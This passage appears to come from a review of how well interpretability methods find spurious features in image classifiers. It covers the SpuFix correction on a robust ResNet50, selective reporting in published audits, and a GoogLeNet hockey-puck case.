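For the ResNet50 trained to resist attacks, the correction lowered accuracy on ImageNet only from 57.4 to 56.8 per cent. If the whole loss fell on the 233 affected classes, accuracy on those classes would have dropped by about 2.6 percentage points. Few of the network's correct answers therefore seem to depend on these features, although they are enough to make it misclassify images when the object is missing. However, the correction raised the network's score on the spurious photographs from 0.630 to 0.763, well short of 1, so the network probably still responds to some of the same features in other ways.

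The published checks also don't show how often explanations are wrong. SNAFUE's results include the thousands of patches that failed, but the other studies mostly report selected cases, such as the six best of 50 photographs, or 100 of 322 features. Researchers have more reason to publish a hospital marker that misleads a network than a suggestion that tests did not confirm, so the published successes probably overstate how reliable the methods are. A fairer audit would list every suggestion before testing any.

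A small average effect can hide classes in which the network relies mostly on a spurious feature. Wagner and colleagues found that GoogLeNet changed its answer for a hockey puck only when their search deleted parts of the players as well as the puck. Neuhaus and colleagues noticed that the standard cropping often cuts the puck out of ImageNet's test images. SpuFix caused new errors on these images, which the network had classified correctly without a puck in view.
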